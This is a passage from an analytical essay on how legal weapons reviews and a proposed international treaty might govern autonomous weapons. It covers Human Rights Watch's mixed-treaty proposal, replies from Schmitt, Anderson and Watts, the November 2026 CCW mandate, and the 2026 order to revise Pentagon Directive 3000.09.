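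A reviewer with such doubts can do more than the ban advocates' argument suggests. Buchan writes that the reviewer may have to restrict a system to defence, limit it to stable settings, or require direct human control the whole time it is deployed. If none of these is adequate, the reviewer may reject the system. A weapons review can therefore secure human control over a particular weapon. But the legal reason for that control is that the machine is unreliable, and this reason gets weaker as engineers improve the software.

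Some ban advocates would want human control even if the software never made a legal error. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (Human Rights Watch and IHRC, 2016) bases this position on "prudential judgment", the ability to apply broad principles and past experience to a particular situation. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) give a related reason that concerns the law more directly. The law of war permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but does not oblige them to, and they think the human capacity to go beyond the letter of the law is central to restraint in war. A soldier may spare a tank crew that has climbed out to eat lunch, but a reviewer looking for breaches of the law would find nothing wrong with a munition that never spares anyone.

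In 2015 the U.S. Delegation noted the argument that LAWS might show no mercy where the law does not require it. It treated this as a moral question, separate from the legal one. It also observed that weapons had become more precise over time, that LAWS might continue the trend, and that war violates human dignity whatever the weapon. If autonomous munitions killed far fewer bystanders, many people would accept the loss of some mercy. A weapons reviewer has no authority to make that choice about values.

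### Repeat reviews and guidance to commanders

Rapid software updates create a problem for legal review that slower weapons programmes rarely faced. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, US Army lawyers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough describe a scenario discussed at a symposium in May 2025, in which an enemy puts tyres on tanks so that autonomous weapons no longer recognise them. The remedy is to retrain the software, perhaps within hours. Under Army rules, a change in the field that substantially alters a weapon's intended use or expected effects invalidates the original legal opinion, and a central office must review the weapon again. McKee and Colclough argue that this office cannot keep up with the pace of change seen in Ukraine.

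They suggest three possible reforms. Legal advisers in the units could do preliminary reviews, with final approval higher up. Regional commands could review changes to a basic system that headquarters has already approved. Or a streamlined board at headquarters could fast-track urgent cases, using AI to help sort them. They also want the Army to define when retraining amounts to a substantial modification.

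That definition matters because the retrained munition's purpose is still to destroy tanks, but its effects may have changed. Software trained to recognise a tank under a pile of tyres may also mistake a lorry delivering tyres for a tank. A rule based only on intended use would not cover this change, and a rule based on expected effects would cover it only if someone foresaw the mistake.

Field reviews would be quicker but probably less thorough. Buchan warns that commanders and their legal advisers may lack the technical knowledge to review AI in the field, or may be unable to reach people who have it. A lawyer in a brigade that is losing vehicles to disguised tanks would also be under some pressure to approve the update.

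Buchan argues that a change requires a new review only if it is material. Turning defensive cyber software into software that attacks enemy networks would qualify, but making a drone lighter to save fuel would not. He rejects the view that states must review AI weapons continuously, which he attributes to some scholars and to states including Australia. But he notes that a system able to learn may keep changing throughout its life. Such a system could become very different from the one the lawyers approved without anyone installing an update, and it is unclear who would notice.

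His more original proposal is that reviewers should write guidance for commanders as well as judge whether a weapon is lawful, because compliance with the rules on protecting civilians usually depends on facts that only the commander has. He imagines an unmanned vehicle armed with a machine gun. It distinguishes fighters from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately otherwise. The reviewer would give commanders a checklist so that they send the vehicle out only in suitable conditions.

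The checklist is a sensible use of the test data, and it partly answers Human Rights Watch's point that much depends on the circumstances of an attack. It helps least with weapons that stay deployed for a long time. The commander can go through the checklist before launching the loitering munition, but not when the bus stops beside the tank, unless the weapon can request instructions. Requiring that ability would restore some human control, though the commander might still respond as reflexively as the operator with the button.

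### Meier's doubts about reviews

Meier made some of the critics' points in his December 2022 post for Articles of War, calling legal reviews the wrong tool for applying the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. He was not discussing a treaty or meaningful human control, and he did not mention the Campaign.

His three reasons were that reviews come late, lawyers are not ethicists, and many AI systems are not weapons. He called the last the most important and illustrated it with Project Convergence, a series of annual Army demonstrations. In 2020 the Army linked three systems. TITAN, a portable ground station still in development, turned data from satellites and other sensors into targeting data. Prometheus used AI to help identify targets and sent their coordinates to FIRESTORM, which matched the targets to available weapons and offered the commander a choice.

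Together they cut the time from receiving sensor data to selecting a weapon from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. In 2020, FIRESTORM found six ways to strike a particular target. A year later, with a better algorithm and more sensors and weapons on the network, it found 21. The commander still decided whether to attack, so none of the three systems needed a weapons review. Meier asked whether the United States should extend reviews to such software, but thought this might be unfeasible or too burdensome.

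All three reasons support the critics to some extent. The group Article 36 had warned in 2016 that a review could become a narrow legal check on a purchase already decided, and Human Rights Watch had complained that reviewers ignore ethics. Project Convergence also illustrates Article 36's broader worry, because the time for human thought shrank from minutes to seconds without anyone building an autonomous weapon. But thinking that a legal review is the wrong place for ethics doesn't commit anyone to a treaty. Meier kept his confidence in reviews as a test of legality and wanted a broader team inside the Pentagon to deal with the ethics.

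The gap he described is narrower for parties to Additional Protocol I, because they must also review new "means" of warfare. Buchan counts software as a means if it feeds directly into targeting, even when humans make the final decision. He applies this to Lavender, an Israeli system that marks suspected militants in Gaza as possible targets. The same reasoning would cover Prometheus and FIRESTORM if a party to the protocol acquired them. Mako and Al-Thani report that operators often spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked before authorising a strike. They stress that American doctrine is different, but in their view the case shows how "appropriate" judgment can become a formality.

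A ban on autonomous weapons would not cover these systems either, because a human still gives the order to attack. To include them, its drafters would have to extend the requirement of meaningful control to decision-support systems and say whether 20 seconds is enough.

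## Do reviews make a treaty unnecessary?

Even if every state reviewed its weapons thoroughly, each would still decide alone, under the treaties it had joined and its own reading of the law. A German and an American reviewer could examine the same loitering munition and the same test data, and disagree about whether two hours is too long to let it search for targets.

Human Rights Watch wants a treaty partly so that states reviewing a weapon would apply the same rule. A common rule would narrow their disagreements, but they might still reach different results, because lawyers can disagree about "meaningful human control" as easily as about the ban on "excessive" civilian harm, which has been treaty law since 1977.

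One state's decision about autonomous weapons also affects other states. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that, according to some senior American defence leaders, the United States may have to develop these weapons if its competitors do. A legal review covers only whether the reviewing state may lawfully use a weapon, not what its rivals will build in response. A treaty could let states agree to give up weapons that none of them would give up alone. Better reviews could not do this, but a treaty would work only if the main rivals joined.

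Ban advocates also expect a clear prohibition to influence even armed groups and states outside the treaty. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) argues that prohibitions do this by creating a stigma, and that they are easier to monitor and enforce than vaguer rules.

The United States never joined the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, yet it has hardly used antipersonnel mines since. In 2024, however, it agreed to send some to Ukraine. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the treaty because of the threat from Russia. Both the stigma against mines and the treaty seem to restrain states least when they feel threatened.

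Human Rights Watch also cites that treaty as evidence that states have already written a rule that depends on human control. It bans mines that explode when a person comes near, but allows mines that a soldier sets off by remote control after looking at the target. An inspector can usually tell these two kinds of mine apart, but two drones may differ only in their software. Each party to a treaty on autonomous weapons would therefore have to rely heavily on its own reviewers to comply.

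### The 1995 ban on blinding lasers

Ban advocates most readily cite a precedent from the CCW itself. In the early 1990s several armies were working on lasers that could permanently blind soldiers. Governments, international organisations and campaigners objected, and in 1995 the CCW's members adopted a protocol banning the use and transfer of these weapons before anyone had fought with them. They did so under the consensus rule that still governs the talks on autonomous weapons. The United States joined the protocol in 2009.

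The ban on blinding laser weapons did not hold back other uses of lasers. Surgeons still use them to correct eyesight, and armed forces still use them against equipment. This is a fair answer to the worry that a treaty on autonomous weapons would stifle civilian robotics.

The precedent is weaker in other respects. Human Rights Watch acknowledges that blinding lasers are a narrower class than autonomous weapons. The 1995 protocol covers lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, so a reviewer can usually tell from the design documents whether it applies. Armies also gave up little by agreeing to it, since they had plenty of other ways to stop a soldier. Autonomy is much more useful to them, for example in a drone that has to keep working after the enemy jams its radio link. The protocol also does not forbid states to develop or produce the lasers, whereas Human Rights Watch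 wants a new treaty to forbid both for certain autonomous weapons.

It is also too late to ban autonomous weapons before they are used. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots (the Campaign's current name), said in November 2026 that the technology "is being deployed on the battlefield", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The laser protocol is good evidence that the CCW can ban a weapon in advance, but not that it can ban a useful one already in service.

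### From a full ban to a mixed treaty

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and the International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons. By 2020 their proposal had become more complicated. Human Rights Watch wanted a treaty to cover every weapon that selects and engages targets by processing sensor data, but to ban only some of them. It would contain three kinds of obligation:

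- **A general duty** to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force, in war and in policing.
- **Prohibitions** on two groups of weapons. One group by its nature operates without meaningful human control, for instance because machine learning makes its effects unpredictable. The other selects people as targets from data such as weight, heat or sound.
- **Positive obligations** to keep meaningful control over all the other weapons in the treaty's scope.

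Under this proposal, the tank-hunting munition might remain legal. It does not target people, and its makers could argue that predictable software, a short flight and a small search area allow a human to keep meaningful control. A version that hunted soldiers by their body heat would be illegal no matter how accurate it was.

The ban on targeting people would also be fairly easy to apply in a weapons review. A lawyer may struggle to say how much human control is meaningful, but the technical description should show whether the software is designed to detect tanks or people. In 2015, American policy already required special approval for weapons that select people, so here the two sides disagree less about which weapons are troubling than about whether officials should be able to grant exceptions.

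Human Rights Watch still wanted binding law six years later. Its *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned, four days before the CCW's Review Conference opened in November 2026, that failure to act decisively there would leave civilians "dangerously exposed".

### Three replies from lawyers

Michael Schmitt, then at the US Naval War College, answered *Losing Humanity* within months in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: A Reply to the Critics* (2013). He accused Human Rights Watch of confusing unlawful weapons with unlawful uses of weapons. He argued that a ban adds nothing because existing law already forbids any weapon that nobody can direct at a lawful target. Weapons that can be directed at one are lawful, in his view, and the law on attacks governs what commanders do with them. Even a system that cannot tell civilians from fighters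 could be lawful in a remote desert with no civilians.

This is a good reply to the claim that autonomous weapons are illegal by nature. But the desert example also shows how easily a weapon can pass a legal review. Schmitt's argument also doesn't cover the arms race between rivals, because a lawful weapon can still push an enemy into building something worse.

Meier draws the same distinction as Schmitt. His 2026 article on the Precision Strike Missile treats the missile's lawfulness and the lawfulness of the strike on Lamerd as separate questions.

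Kenneth Anderson, Daniel Reisner and Matthew Waxman made a more practical case in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014). Anderson and Waxman are American law professors, and Reisner once headed the Israeli military's international law department. They argued that weapons become autonomous one function at a time, so there is no obvious point at which a ban should begin. They also argued that a ban might rule out weapons that would spare civilians better than soldiers do. They wanted states to adapt existing law in stages and develop shared standards as they learned what the technology could do.

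They were right that it would be hard to draw a line. Noah Tan observed in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) that people still could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. But their alternative, law that adapts in stages, has not done well. Such law has to keep up with the weapons, and in the twelve years after their article the CCW's members produced some general principles and a non-binding text. In 2018 the United States itself called it impractical to codify best practices on human-machine interaction. The mixed treaty also meets part of their objection, since it would regulate many weapons that the 2012 proposal might have banned.

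Meier is close to these three on method. In his own writing he recommends early and repeated reviews, and as a delegate he presented the American proposal for a guide to best practice. But he has been more cautious about the ban itself. His 2018 chapter left open which side would prove right, so the claim that a ban is misguided is his allies' view and not necessarily his own.

A third argument appeared in the same 2016 issue of the Temple journal as Meier's article. In *Autonomous Weapons: Regulation Tolerant or Regulation Resistant?*, the law professor Sean Watts used the history of arms control to argue that some weapons tolerate legal regulation and others resist it. Submarines are a familiar example of resistance. In 1936 states agreed that a submarine must get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship, but within a few years both sides in the Second World War had largely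 abandoned the rule. If autonomous weapons prove as useful as submarines, a treaty might fail in the same way.

That is a serious warning to advocates of a ban, but it does little to support the case for weapons reviews. A government that would break a treaty to keep a useful weapon is unlikely to give it up because one of its own lawyers objects. States may also accept a ban on autonomous weapons that hunt people while refusing any limit on missile defences. Meier does not make Watts's argument in his 2022 or 2026 posts.

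### Can states have both?

None of the three replies shows that a state must choose between reviews and a treaty. A new treaty would give reviewers one more rule to check weapons against, as the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers did. *Losing Humanity* called for both a ban and reviews that start at the beginning of development and continue through testing.

But a treaty would change the result of a review only in states that joined it. If the United States stayed out, its reviewers would still find no specific rule against autonomy, unless the prohibition eventually became customary law. The treaty could still affect American weapons indirectly. An ally that had joined could not buy a banned munition, and it might refuse to let American forces launch one from its territory, depending on the wording of the treaty's ban on assistance.

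Reviews and a treaty do compete in diplomacy. Delegates have only a few weeks a year in Geneva, and a government that doesn't want a treaty can use up that time discussing better reviews. The United States described its guide as an interim step, but no rule required a further one.

### What states agreed in Geneva

The CCW's members took up part of the American approach in 2019, when they adopted eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. One principle repeats the duty in Article 36 almost word for word. Others confirm that IHL applies in full and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use the weapons.

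Human Rights Watch considered the principles inadequate, and they were clearly inadequate as a constraint. They are not binding, and the one on reviews refers states back to their existing obligations. The principles also did little for Meier's side, since they contain no guidance on how to review a weapon for a government that has never done so.

In 2023 the members told their expert group to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", that is, whether it would be binding. The group finished on 4 September 2026. The News International's *128 countries agree on framework for global rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the member states had agreed on a non-binding text that could lead to international rules. Ten days earlier, the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC had jointly called the group's work "an ideal basis" for negotiations.

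How much support a treaty has depends on what is counted. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) gives two counts, one of states that favour binding law in general and one of states ready to negotiate from the expert group's draft. Stop Killer Robots published two more counts that autumn, in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* and *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Automated Decision Research is the campaign's monitoring team, so all four counts come from supporters of a treaty.

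| States | What they supported | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | A legally binding instrument, in general terms | At any time up to September 2026 | Automated Decision Research |
| 76, of which 70 are CCW members | Negotiations based on the expert group's draft | Up to 4 September 2026 | Automated Decision Research |
| 163 | A UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons | October 2026 | Stop Killer Robots |
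| 98 | A legally binding instrument | Midway through the Review Conference, November 2026 | Stop Killer Robots |

The largest number is probably the least informative, because a state can vote for a resolution without committing itself to a treaty. The figure of 98 may also be too high, because The Science Diplomat described the same states as supporting a binding instrument or being open to one. The 76 states endorsed drafts under discussion between May 2025 and the start of the last session, not necessarily the text that session produced.

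Seventy is a majority of the CCW's 128 members, but the CCW does not decide by majority. Support is also lower among the states that speak most. Automated Decision Research found that of the 26 countries most active in the March 2026 session, 13 supported a binding instrument, eight did not and five had not declared a position. Russia spoke most, and the United States was among the top five.

The Review Conference ended in the early hours of 21 November 2026, after five days of talks. Its president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thoni, announced that the members had "agreed to launch the elaboration of an international instrument", which should take two years. According to The New Indian Express, Thoni told reporters that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weak wording to opposition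 from large arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel, and notes that the agreement leaves open whether any future measures will be binding.

Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch called the outcome disappointing. Their disappointment is understandable, since Goose had hoped in 2015 that formal negotiations would produce a finished protocol within a year or two. Still, the mandate goes further than the document on good practice that the United States requested in 2016, because the members have now agreed to work on an instrument about the weapons themselves.

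Thoni expected the work to establish which weapons "can be forbidden according to international humanitarian law" and which weapons states can only regulate. That resembles the mixed treaty Human Rights Watch proposed. But if the drafters forbid only what humanitarian law already forbids, the treaty will restate Schmitt's position, and the tank-hunting munition will still pass its review.

### The order to revise Directive 3000.09

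Until at least 2028, the world will depend mainly on existing law and each government's own rules. The American rules are among the most developed, but a 2026 decision in Washington showed how easily they can change.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Secretary of War (the defence secretary's new title) to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The version to be updated, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), had replaced the 2012 original. The memorandum directs the armed forces to adopt AI faster and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires AI systems to be reliable, controllable and operated in accordance with the law. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as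 needed, a weaker requirement than human approval of each attack. It does not mention weapons reviews or human judgment over the use of force.

Critics doubted that 90 days was enough. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops by mistake, and warned that an enemy might deliberately trigger accidents with hastily fielded systems. Outsiders will struggle to judge what any revision changes in practice. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has said little about how it has applied the directive, or to which weapons.

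The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan wrote about it. The deadline was 3 September, the day before the expert group in Geneva finished its work. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version.

A revision need not weaken the directive and could broaden it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, recommends treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon agreed, systems like FIRESTORM might need approval under the directive, and the department would have to decide the question Meier raised, whether to extend weapons reviews to them. The memorandum also orders standard methods for testing AI in national security, which would give reviewers better evidence.

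The order puts in question the policy checks that the United States held up in Geneva as a model for other states, including its standard of appropriate human judgment. The legal review does not depend on Directive 3000.09, but because the United States has not joined Additional Protocol I, its requirement for a review is also largely a matter of policy, and a later administration could rewrite that too. Congress could make some rules harder to change by putting them into law. A Senate panel took a step in that direction in mid-2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

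A directive is easy to revise, and one reviewed every year can keep up with software in a way that a treaty cannot. But other governments have no say in the changes and may not learn how the Pentagon applies them. By contrast, a state that wants to leave the CCW or one of its protocols must give a year's notice, and if it is at war when the year ends, it remains bound until the fighting is over.
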